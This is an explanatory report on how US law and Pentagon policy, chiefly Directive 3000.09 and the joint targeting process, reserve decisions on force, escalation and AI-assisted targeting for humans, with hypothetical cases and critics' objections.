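# How military and intelligence policy keeps humans in control of decisions on force and escalation

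## Who decides on force, and what human control means in policy

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, guide weapons, sort intelligence and draft options for commanders. Governments have written rules that reserve some of the resulting decisions for people. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025) adopted the first national policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012. One rule may now govern the last seconds of a missile's flight, and another the software used to prepare a president's briefing. People who disagree about "human control" may therefore be thinking of different decisions without realizing it.

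### Four decisions about force

The largest decision is whether to go to war, and the US Constitution splits it between Congress, which can declare war, and the President, who commands the armed forces. Congress has not formally declared war since the Second World War, as PBS notes, so in practice the argument is about the War Powers Resolution of 1973. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) explains that the President must notify congressional leaders within 48 hours of sending forces into actual or imminent hostilities. After 60 days he must end their involvement unless Congress has authorised it or extended the period. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the forces need them to withdraw safely.

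The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities", and presidents have interpreted the word narrowly. Barack Obama maintained in 2011 that air strikes in Libya did not count as hostilities, according to the National Constitution Center. The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 without authorisation from Congress. Donald Trump notified Congress on 2 March, according to ABC News (2026), and his administration later argued that a ceasefire on 7 April had ended the hostilities within the 60-day limit, although an American naval blockade continued. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*, a summary of a briefing for congressional staff on 29 May, reports that Tess Bridgeman, a former White House legal adviser, disagreed and said the 60-day clock had never stopped.

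Escalation, a move to a wider or more violent level of conflict, is a separate decision. The President normally makes it, acting through the secretary of defense and the combatant commanders who run operations, though a ship's captain who fires in self-defence can escalate a crisis without intending to. The War Powers Resolution covers one form of escalation by also requiring the President to report reinforcements that "substantially enlarge" combat-equipped forces already in a foreign country. Because that test measures the size of the force, it does not cover bombing a new class of target with aircraft already in place, which may escalate a war far more.

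Below that, a commander or an officer with delegated authority approves a target, judging that a particular building or vehicle is a lawful objective, that it is worth attacking, and that the risk to civilians is acceptable. Finally, a pilot, a gunner or a drone operator releases the weapon.

A hypothetical crisis shows how AI can be used at all four levels. A coastal state threatens to close a strait while American warships escort tankers through it. On Monday a program that combines satellite images with intercepted radio traffic estimates an 80 percent chance of an attack within three days, which leads the President to consider striking first. On Tuesday a language model drafts options for the regional commander and ranks strikes on mainland missile depots above a larger escort. The President agrees to the strikes. On Wednesday targeting software lists 40 launchers, and an officer approves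 31 of them as targets. That night the military launches a group of loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find something to attack. They search a strip of coast for radar signals and dive on the source of any signal that matches one in their stored library.

People signed off at every stage, but that doesn't mean they made four independent checks. If the radio traffic came from an exercise, the estimate, the ranking and the target list may all rest on the same misreading, and each official may feel reassured because the others agreed. The programs used from Monday to Wednesday are decision-support systems, which make proposals and leave the decision to a person. Their obvious danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

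The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy applies only to that last night. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The law of war still applies to the officer who approves the launchers as targets, but the directive's tests do not apply to the software that found them. Analysts have started to object to this boundary. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues for treating the whole software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) is more cautious and asks the Pentagon to clarify how its definitions would classify AI agents that propose courses of action.

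### Which rules outrank which

American rules on these decisions come in several kinds.

| Kind of rule | Who can change it | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Yes, apart from classified annexes |
| Presidential memorandum | The sitting President | Sometimes, and often only in part |
| Department directive | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | Often |
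| Doctrine | The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or a single service for its own | Much of it |
| Rules of engagement | The President, the secretary and, within limits, commanders | Rarely |
| Contract | The agency and the company together | Rarely in full |

A statute outranks a presidential memorandum, which outranks a Pentagon directive. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump rescinded an earlier presidential memorandum on AI, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and called for a classified annex. He could do all of that alone, but he could not override a statute, so the memorandum applies only so far as it is "consistent with applicable law". It also doesn't give anyone outside the government a right to enforce it in court.

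The Pentagon's standard for human control is set in department policy. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 wording, which was still the latest public version in early December 2026, and a successor could replace it without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and give reasons. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would move policy on autonomous weapons into statute.

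It is harder to tell how binding an official's memo is. In 2021 the Pentagon circulated one with six tenets for responsible AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of AI projects for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, described it as "not a department instruction" but something the department had signalled that its staff should implement. Her survey shows the effect of that status. Four of ten officials working on ten AI projects reported that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

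Officials can also start large changes by memo before anyone has settled what those changes need from Congress. On 30 September 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered work on an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reads existing law as allowing the President to create the command himself, though its special budget and buying powers may require legislation. But Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command itself needs statutory authorisation. The project's two leaders addressed this in a memo of 30 November, on a page the public knows of only because a reporter obtained it. They wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

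Doctrine is the armed forces' account of how to fight, and a commander may depart from it for good reason. Rules of engagement are orders on when, where and against whom forces may fire. They are often the tightest limit on the person firing, because breaking them means disobeying an order. Commanders keep most of these rules secret.

A contract binds only the parties to it and cannot make an unlawful use lawful. It can still narrow what the military does with a company's software, if the company insists on limits and the government agrees. The Pentagon moved against such limits in January 2026 with a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. NSPM-11 similarly directs agencies to use contract clauses, among other means, to ensure that no company can disable an AI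 system on which American forces depend.

Independently of the ranking, lawyers distinguish between "Title 10" and "Title 50" authority, named after two parts of the US Code. Title 10 organises the armed forces, and military operations under it run through the military chain of command, overseen by the armed services committees of Congress. Title 50 contains the main intelligence statutes, including those on covert action, and the intelligence committees oversee most activities under it. The labels are shorthand (the War Powers Resolution is itself in Title 50), and the Pentagon has its own intelligence agencies. Still, the authority behind a drone flight may determine which official must approve it and which committee must receive a report, even when the drone, software and location are the same.

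### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion of human control uses the image of a loop. With a human *in* the loop, a person must act before the system does. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. *Out of* the loop, the system acts with no further human step. The Congressional Research Service matches the three terms to the Pentagon's categories:

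- **In the loop** corresponds to a *semi-autonomous weapon system*, which engages only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A homing missile belongs here if someone chose the tank it is chasing, even though nobody steers it.
- **On the loop** corresponds to an *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system*, whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement.
- **Out of the loop** corresponds to an *autonomous weapon system* without that supervision. Israel's Harpy drone, decades old, can circle for up to nine hours and attack any radar whose emissions match its onboard library.

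The directive's term "autonomous weapon system" covers both of the last two, because even a weapon with added supervision selects and engages targets without further action by an operator.

A weapon's place on this scale can depend as much on orders as on engineering. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. A change of procedure could move the same aircraft to another category overnight, and an outside observer would not see the difference.

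Officers have also mistakenly believed that Pentagon policy requires a human in the loop. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said the policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. Gregory Allen wrote in 2022, in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, that Pelini was "simply wrong". No Pentagon policy contained that requirement or the phrase "human in the loop".

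### Judgment or control

The directive requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government explained that this is because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions inside one weapon. Judgment here covers the broader choice of how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not mean manual control.

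Campaigners and many states prefer the term *meaningful human control*, which they usually interpret as requiring more direct control over each attack. This term has no agreed definition either.

The American standard and meaningful human control can lead to different conclusions about the loitering munitions in the strait. Suppose the commander knows how they work, has good grounds to think that every radar on that strip of coast is military, and limits the search to six hours. That may well meet the American standard, since a person decided where, when and against what to use force. But it fails a strict reading of meaningful human control, because nobody looked at the particular radar before the drone hit it. If the enemy moves a radar beside a clinic in the fifth hour, nobody will have taken the clinic into account.

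A flexible standard is useful because a crew facing twenty incoming missiles has no time to approve twenty interceptors, and could lose the ship if a rule required it. But a flexible standard also lets an official call almost any arrangement appropriate to its circumstances, and critics have no fixed requirement to cite in response. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but judged it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. A standard of "meaningful" control would have the same problem unless states also agreed on what a person must know, how long they must have and what they must be able to stop.

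### Approving a system and approving a use

Approving a type of weapon and approving each use of it are separate decisions, made by different people with different information. In the directive's senior review, top Pentagon officials approve some autonomous weapons as types, before development and again before fielding. The reviewers have test results and plans, but they don't know which coast the weapon will search or who lives there. The commander who sends it out knows something about that, but has to trust other people's tests of the software. The directive therefore also requires combatant commanders to use such weapons in line with their testing, training and approval, and with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

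The legal review of new weapons also approves a type of weapon rather than each use of it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances, but not to publish their findings. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires one for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A favourable review means that the weapon has lawful uses, and the commander must still decide whether a particular attack is one of them.

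Under the directive, an approved type of weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings come to "substantially differ" from those already approved. This rule is hard to apply to software because developers retrain models all the time. Allen warned that a full review after every retraining could become an insurmountable barrier, and suggested that reviewers approve the retraining process and list in advance the changes that would require another review. That seems workable while engineers control the updates, but it is much less reassuring for a weapon that keeps learning after deployment, because an enemy can feed it misleading data and nobody will have tested the version that results. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (2026) raises concerns about such weapons.

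Approval of each use also becomes a weaker form of control as the number of targets grows. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, a pace that AI-assisted systems helped it reach. That averages one target every 86 seconds. Many officers presumably shared the work, and planners may have chosen many of the targets long before, so the figure doesn't prove that anyone approved a strike that quickly. But a rule that a person must approve every target could be met at that pace or at a tenth of it, with very different degrees of human control.

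## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and its senior review

When a commander has only seconds for each target, much of the human judgment has to come earlier, while engineers design the weapon and officials decide whether the armed forces may have it. Directive 3000.09 governs that earlier stage in the United States. Its design and testing rules apply to most weapons with some autonomy, and a smaller group must also pass a review by senior Pentagon officials.

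### From 2012 to 2023

The Department of Defense issued the directive, signed by Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter, on 21 November 2012. Amendments in May 2017 only updated titles and references, according to the summary of changes in Department of Defense (2012). The Pentagon split its acquisition office in two in 2018, adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and created the post of chief digital and AI officer in 2022. The directive did not reflect these changes, and it was due to expire in November 2022.

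The Pentagon released the revised directive on 25 January 2023. In the Pentagon's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that the core "remains unchanged". Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision as director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and attributed the timing to bureaucratic deadlines, Breaking Defense reported. The revision kept the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" word for word.

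But some of the refinements changed which weapons need approval. The best guide to them is *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), a clause-by-clause commentary by Paul Scharre. He led the working group that drafted the 2012 text and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Neither version of the directive requires a human in the loop or bans any type of weapon. Horowitz acknowledged that "the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system." Senior officials may approve a weapon that selects its own targets, including people.

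### Three classes of weapon

The three classes differ in who selects the target and who can stop the attack. In a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the target, but software may find and track possible targets, identify them, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to the target. The class includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. For these, the armed forces must rely on tactics and procedures that maximise the chance that only the operator's chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on, but the directive sets no minimum for that chance.

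An operator may also select a "specific target group", a term the 2023 revision defined for the first time. It means a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class of targets or a model of tank. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the revision, because confusion over the term had blurred the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Without the definition, a developer could have argued that "enemy tanks" were a group and that a drone hunting them across a province was semi-autonomous.

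Under the directive, an autonomous weapon, which selects its own targets, counts as operator-supervised only if its operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so watching the attack on a screen is not enough if they have no time to stop it.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance or systems that are not weapons. Being outside the directive is different from being exempt from senior review, although people often list cyber weapons among the exemptions. An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's design and testing rules, whereas the directive would impose no requirements on a program that chose for itself which enemy networks to damage. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive also does not cover the CIA, although the agency has played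 an active role in the use of armed drones.

### Design and testing

Every weapon the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones, must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre reads the new wording as ruling out autonomous weapons with no limits on time or geography. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intended a week-long search of a large sea area could still comply.

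Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off. The relevant staff must also be able to audit and explain the technology and the data behind it. That requirement is new and hard to meet with deep neural networks, because even their developers often can't trace how the networks reach their outputs.

Testers have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. They must also test later changes to make sure an update has not damaged a safety feature. These duties apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, including through a fast-track purchase.

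The 2012 directive required tests to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected, while the 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence". The new version also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Human Rights Watch considers this a weaker requirement. The wording is weaker, but it may also be more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how software will behave in a battle. The directive sets no error rate, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

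Compliance may be harder to secure after a system is fielded than during testing. KJZZ reports that in the congressional audit of ten AI projects published in October 2026, three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. The projects included surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons, so this is only indirect evidence about systems under the directive.

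### Which weapons skip the senior review

The 2023 text exempts four kinds of use:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, as long as they select only materiel (equipment) as targets;
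- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

The condition about modes prevents developers from avoiding review by pointing to a weapon's more cautious setting. Many weapons have several settings, and the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defences can run with more or less human involvement. These two are mostly exempt from review anyway, because shooting down incoming missiles under supervision is the standard case of the defensive exemption.

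The 2023 revision widened that defensive exemption. The old text required the weapon to be at the base or on board the ship it defended, so someone nearby could shut it down by hand. Now it can be elsewhere on a network. Breaking Defense concluded that the directive lets such a weapon keep firing even when the network fails and its distant operator can no longer see or intervene. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before a missile attack, but it could also get people killed if the software makes a mistake, as happened with Patriot batteries in 2003. The text doesn't clearly support this reading, because the exemption covers only operator-supervised weapons, and a weapon whose operator can't intervene hardly fits that definition. But the directive doesn't explicitly require such a weapon to cease fire when it loses its link.

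The exemption for defending drones is new, and Scharre notes that it lacks the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks that applies to defending people. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much of the clause depends on the word "defending". He imagined a robotic dog carrying supplies, with an autonomous gun to protect itself. If the dog wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could open fire even if no senior official had reviewed the weapon, so long as it did not target people, although the tanks would have people inside them. The word "defending" and the requirement for a supervising operator still limit this example, but a drone deep in enemy territory could treat almost anything around it as a threat.

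In practice, the service or agency developing the weapon first judges whether an exemption applies. The 2012 procedure did not require the developer to consider the question. Since 2023, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment has had to ensure that the Pentagon's purchasing rules require a written record of each decision to exempt a weapon. Officials should make that record before formal development and again before fielding. This should keep them from overlooking the review, but it does less to stop them from avoiding it by describing a weapon optimistically.

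### How the review works

A service that thinks its weapon needs approval sends a request to the under secretary for policy, marked for the director of emerging capabilities policy. If the service isn't sure, it can consult the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 revision created. The group brings together staff from the policy, acquisition and research offices, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the operational test director and parts of the Joint Staff. It advises the services on whether a weapon needs review and how to deal with likely problems, and it helps the senior officials during the review but has no vote.

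Each stage requires approval from three officials.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | A design that allows appropriate judgment in the planned way of using the weapon | A demonstration that the equipment, doctrine and training allow it |
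| Control of attacks | A design that respects the intended time and area, and a concept of use that accounts for risks to non-targets | Controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear ways to switch functions on and off |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Assessed performance in such conditions, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves |
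| Security and failures | A design that minimises failures and their consequences | Working safeguards, and monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| AI principles | Plans for consistency with the Pentagon's ethical principles and responsible-AI strategy | Consistent deployment and use |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

The reviewers must consider how forces will use the weapon as well as how it works. A loitering munition might pass review for use against ships on the open sea but not for use near a port, where the risk to non-targets is much greater.

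In a major programme, "formal development" begins only at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product. In other programmes it begins after the preliminary design review. Horowitz stressed that the directive's reviews do not cover the laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments that come before formal development. In early 2023 this excluded some of the most advanced American projects, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship. By the time three officials first examine a weapon, a service may have spent years working on it and building support for it.

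The directive defines "fielding" broadly, as making a weapon available for operational use by any purchasing route, even as part of a prototyping project. A commander who received a few experimental drones for a real mission would be fielding them, whatever the contract called them, and would need the second approval unless an exemption or waiver applied.

Each of the three must approve, and a refusal is meant to be final. The accompanying flowchart ends a failed review with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." The directive has no procedure for settling a disagreement among the three.

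The check on AI principles may be the weakest part of the evidence because it depends on expertise that the Pentagon is short of. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps train staff in the department's guidelines, had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ. The auditors found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The senior reviewers can draw on other offices, but a service preparing its case will find few specialists to ask.

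### The waiver

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need." The directive does not define that phrase, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require anyone to publish it. Scharre calls the provision an escape clause from the approval process.

A waiver of the senior review became easier to request in 2023. The old wording joined the three approving officials with "and", so all three had to ask the deputy secretary together. The new wording joins four officials with "or", so any one of them can ask alone. They are the three under secretaries with a role in the reviews and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Suppose the under secretary for policy refuses to approve a new anti-ship drone because its makers have tested it only in calm seas, and a crisis then breaks out. The vice chairman could request a waiver the same day despite that objection.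 The deputy secretary would still have to agree, so the decision could be traced to one senior official.

The waiver lifts only the requirements of the senior review. The separate rules on design and testing still apply, so a weapon that receives a waiver must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment, but senior officials outside the service no longer have to verify that it does.

The 2012 directive let the deputy secretary waive everything in the review guidelines except the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of these weapons, and other Pentagon directives govern how they do so. The most natural reading is that lawyers must still review the weapons, but that after a waiver senior officials need not confirm that the legal review is complete before a weapon goes into use.

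### A swarm and a scattered formation

Just Security describes a case in which the classes become harder to tell apart. Reconnaissance aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks. When a brigade's drone swarm arrives to attack it twenty minutes later, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones may search for them.

Classification starts when a service proposes the swarm for development. The directive's flowchart has four questions, and a yes to any of them exempts the weapon from the senior review.

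- Does an earlier approval cover the weapon, or do its makers intend it for use only as a semi-autonomous weapon? The service would probably answer yes to the latter. It plans for an operator to select a particular formation, which is almost exactly the directive's own example of a specific target group.
- Is it a supervised defence of crewed vehicles or bases against a sudden or massed attack? No, because the brigade is on the offensive.
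- Is it a supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles? Again no, unless someone stretches "defending" to cover drones that have flown into enemy territory to attack.
- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? No.

The swarm can therefore go through ordinary procurement without the senior review only if it is semi-autonomous, as claimed. Otherwise it needs both approvals.

Suppose the scattered tanks numbered ten and could each cover 30 kilometres an hour across country. In 20 minutes a tank could have gone 10 kilometres in any direction, so it could be hiding anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. Other tanks may be in that area too, perhaps from a unit withdrawing under a local ceasefire.

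If the reconnaissance aircraft has kept track of all ten vehicles and passes their positions to the drones, there is a good case for calling the weapon semi-autonomous. The drones are attacking the vehicles an operator chose, even though those vehicles are no longer in formation. On a stricter reading of "formation", the operator chose a group that no longer exists, so the drones should turn back or request new instructions. Neither reading requires the drones to select targets.

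The drones are harder to classify if they lose track of the tanks and search the area for anything that resembles the right model. The directive expressly excludes a model of tank from its definition of a specific target group. The search looks autonomous even within a set boundary, because the drones still decide which vehicle to hit. But a defender of the semi-autonomous label could point to the rule for "fire and forget" missiles, which requires only that procedures maximise the chance of finding the chosen targets. If intelligence officers were confident that there were no other tanks within 30 kilometres, the drones would almost certainly select the tanks the operator had chosen. Whether the drones counted as semi-autonomous would then seem to depend on whether they were searching an empty desert or the area beside a busy road, even if their software was the same.

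The design rules offer a partial answer. A weapon that can't complete its attack as the commander intended has to stop or seek more input. If the commander meant "those ten tanks", the drones must not attack an eleventh, but the rule helps much less if the commander meant "the tanks in that valley". The weapon also can't seek input if an enemy jams the radio. The 2012 text required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to be designed so that it would not select new targets by itself if it lost communications. The 2023 revision omits that sentence. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies the same requirement, but engineers no longer have an explicit instruction to follow.

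The brigade also has a duty through the combatant commander above it, who must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that needs senior approval without obtaining that approval. A swarm that entered service as semi-autonomous may not be switched to searching for tanks because its targets have moved. The rule is clear on paper, but in the field a tired officer with a fading radio link may have to recognise that a permitted pursuit has become a prohibited search, and let the tanks go. If the drones then hit the wrong vehicles, Just Security adds, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

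### What is known of its use

In 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". According to Human Rights Watch, the Congressional Research Service also found that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. The Service explained that the United States was not known to be developing the kind of weapons the review covers.

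Breaking Defense offered two possible explanations for the 2019 statement: either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to trigger the review, or any that did had received a waiver. The first seems more likely, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. A service has a strong incentive to keep a project experimental, describe it as defensive or require an operator's click, because each of these avoids review by the three officials. The review's main effect may have been to make designers prefer weapons in which a person selects the target, but the absence of reviews is also consistent with designers having learned to describe their projects in ways that avoid one.

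Officials then became less forthcoming. At a Pentagon briefing on 30 January 2023, campaigners asked whether any weapon had gone through the review, a question that could be answered without naming one. An official replied that staff were constantly discussing how particular weapons fell under the directive, but that he could not comment on individual systems.

There were no known reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no known Pentagon statement ruling it out, according to a July 2026 article in Just Security. The directive allows any weapon that receives the required approvals, so the article goes too far in reading it to mean that the military did not then authorise such deployments. The article also said that Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, might eventually produce such a weapon.

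### The argument over loopholes

Human Rights Watch criticised the revision within weeks of its release. It noted that the Pentagon had replaced "shall" with "will" throughout, but an official told campaigners that the change was only meant to follow the Pentagon's style guide, which forbids "shall". The group also feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" would exclude harm to people and objects that the weapon had not aimed at. That fear seems overstated, because the definition still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

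Its objections to the waiver and to secrecy are harder to answer. The public can't tell how often the deputy secretary has waived the review, or who decided that a given weapon didn't need one. The organisation also objects that nobody has explained who decides what level of human judgment is appropriate. On paper, the three officials decide this for weapons that reach the senior review, but for an exempt weapon the decision stays with the service that wants it and the commanders who use it.

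Horowitz defended the directive modestly, as a set of procedures that made officials examine a weapon twice before troops received it, and said the revision made those procedures clearer. Scharre agreed that the old text had been unclear, telling Breaking Defense that a programme manager might not have known whom to approach or how to begin. The working group and the flowchart are improvements because a review can't protect anyone if managers don't know how to start it, but they also make approval easier to get. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to "give a green light" to project managers, who would now know which criteria they had to satisfy.

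The two sides largely agree on what the directive does. Human Rights Watch criticizes it for banning nothing, and Horowitz agreed that it doesn't ban anything. They disagree about whether some weapons should never be approved. One example is a drone that searches a town for enemy soldiers and kills them without further human action. Human Rights Watch wants a law against such a drone, both because it targets people and because nobody controls the individual attack. Under the directive, the drone would need the senior review because no exemption applies, and three officials could then approve it. In an emergency, the deputy secretary could allow it without their approval.

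The protection therefore depends on whether those officials are willing to refuse. They answer to a secretary who may want the weapon, and they can't cite any absolute limit that the department has promised to keep. But they see the test results and can reject a bad weapon that no treaty would have banned. Outsiders would need a count of the approvals, refusals and waivers to weigh these points properly, and the official at the 2023 briefing would not give one.

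### The late update and the push for speed

The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September, but as of 2 December there was no public report of a revised version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it. Just Security had urged the Pentagon to use the update to settle how tightly an operator must define a target group. The public text still leaves that question open, including in the case of the scattered tanks.

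The Pentagon has meanwhile reorganised the offices that pursue these weapons. When he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, Hegseth complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent reports that the command is to reach initial operational readiness by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to help build and sustain uncrewed weapons quickly and cheaply. According to National Law Review, the office preparing for the command will also prototype an acquisition process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, though the military services will keep most of the money and purchasing.

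None of these announced plans changes which officials must approve a weapon. The directive applies to every combatant command, so a new one would need the same approvals for the same weapons. A new command could still influence the review, because a four-star commander whose whole task is to get drones into service would be a powerful applicant. Under a Senate committee's version, the command would also have its own authority over operational testing, so the organisation that wanted a weapon would produce some of the evidence on which the senior officials rely.

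Hegseth's memo of 28 September on defences against drones has a more immediate effect. Many counter-drone weapons are operator-supervised systems that shoot at equipment to defend a base, so they fall under the defensive exemption and never reach the senior review. This makes their legal and safety reviews more important, and the memo shortens both. It sets a target of 10 days for a legal review once the lawyers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Where tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals so that operators can start using the system before the full paperwork is complete.

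The memo also makes refusing a request more work. An official who rejects one must sign an explanation, which goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the applicant must notify the secretary's office. There is a sound case for these rules, since a base without defences is also at risk and people can die if approval is slow. But an official who approves a request too readily has no similar duty to explain the decision.

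A corrected copy of the Pentagon's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, changed how legal reviews reach the general counsel's office. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that services must now send completed reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. The earlier version sent them through a deputy general counsel responsible for the Pentagon's new weapons portfolios, who was also to help coordinate "a fielding review". The corrected copy drops that line. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the deletion, which may only reflect a change in which lawyer does the work and doesn't establish that any review has been abolished.

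## Approving targets that AI proposes: American doctrine and Israeli practice

Directive 3000.09 did not apply to the software that helped American officers choose targets in Iran. Civilians are instead meant to be protected by the targeting process, a series of checks that a proposed target must pass before anyone may attack it. People take part at every stage, so civilians' safety depends on how well they do the checks.

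The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the targeting process in Joint Publication 3-60, *Joint Targeting*. They revised it in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but the latest public edition dates from 2018, according to a Bloomberg report on the newest text carried by NDTV.

### From a nomination to a strike

The 2018 edition of the American doctrine divides targeting into six phases, which later editions probably keep. Software now does part of the work in every phase. The main program is Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is the best public description of it.

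| Phase | What people do | What Maven can do |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | The commander sets the aims and the limits | Show forces and civilian populations on one map |
| Target development | Analysts identify, check and rank targets | Combine intelligence and label objects in images |
| Capabilities analysis | Planners match weapons to targets | Propose and rank aircraft and other assets |
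| Commander's decision | The commander approves the list and assigns units | Compare options by time, distance and fuel |
| Planning and execution | Crews make final checks and attack | Pass on the order to strike |
| Assessment | Analysts judge the result | Show images of the damage |

Suppose an analyst believes that a building beside a harbour stores sea mines. She nominates it as a target and opens an electronic folder recording its location, its function and why its loss would hurt the enemy. A manual from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs sets the standard for such folders. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes the manual's warning, printed in bold, that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies".

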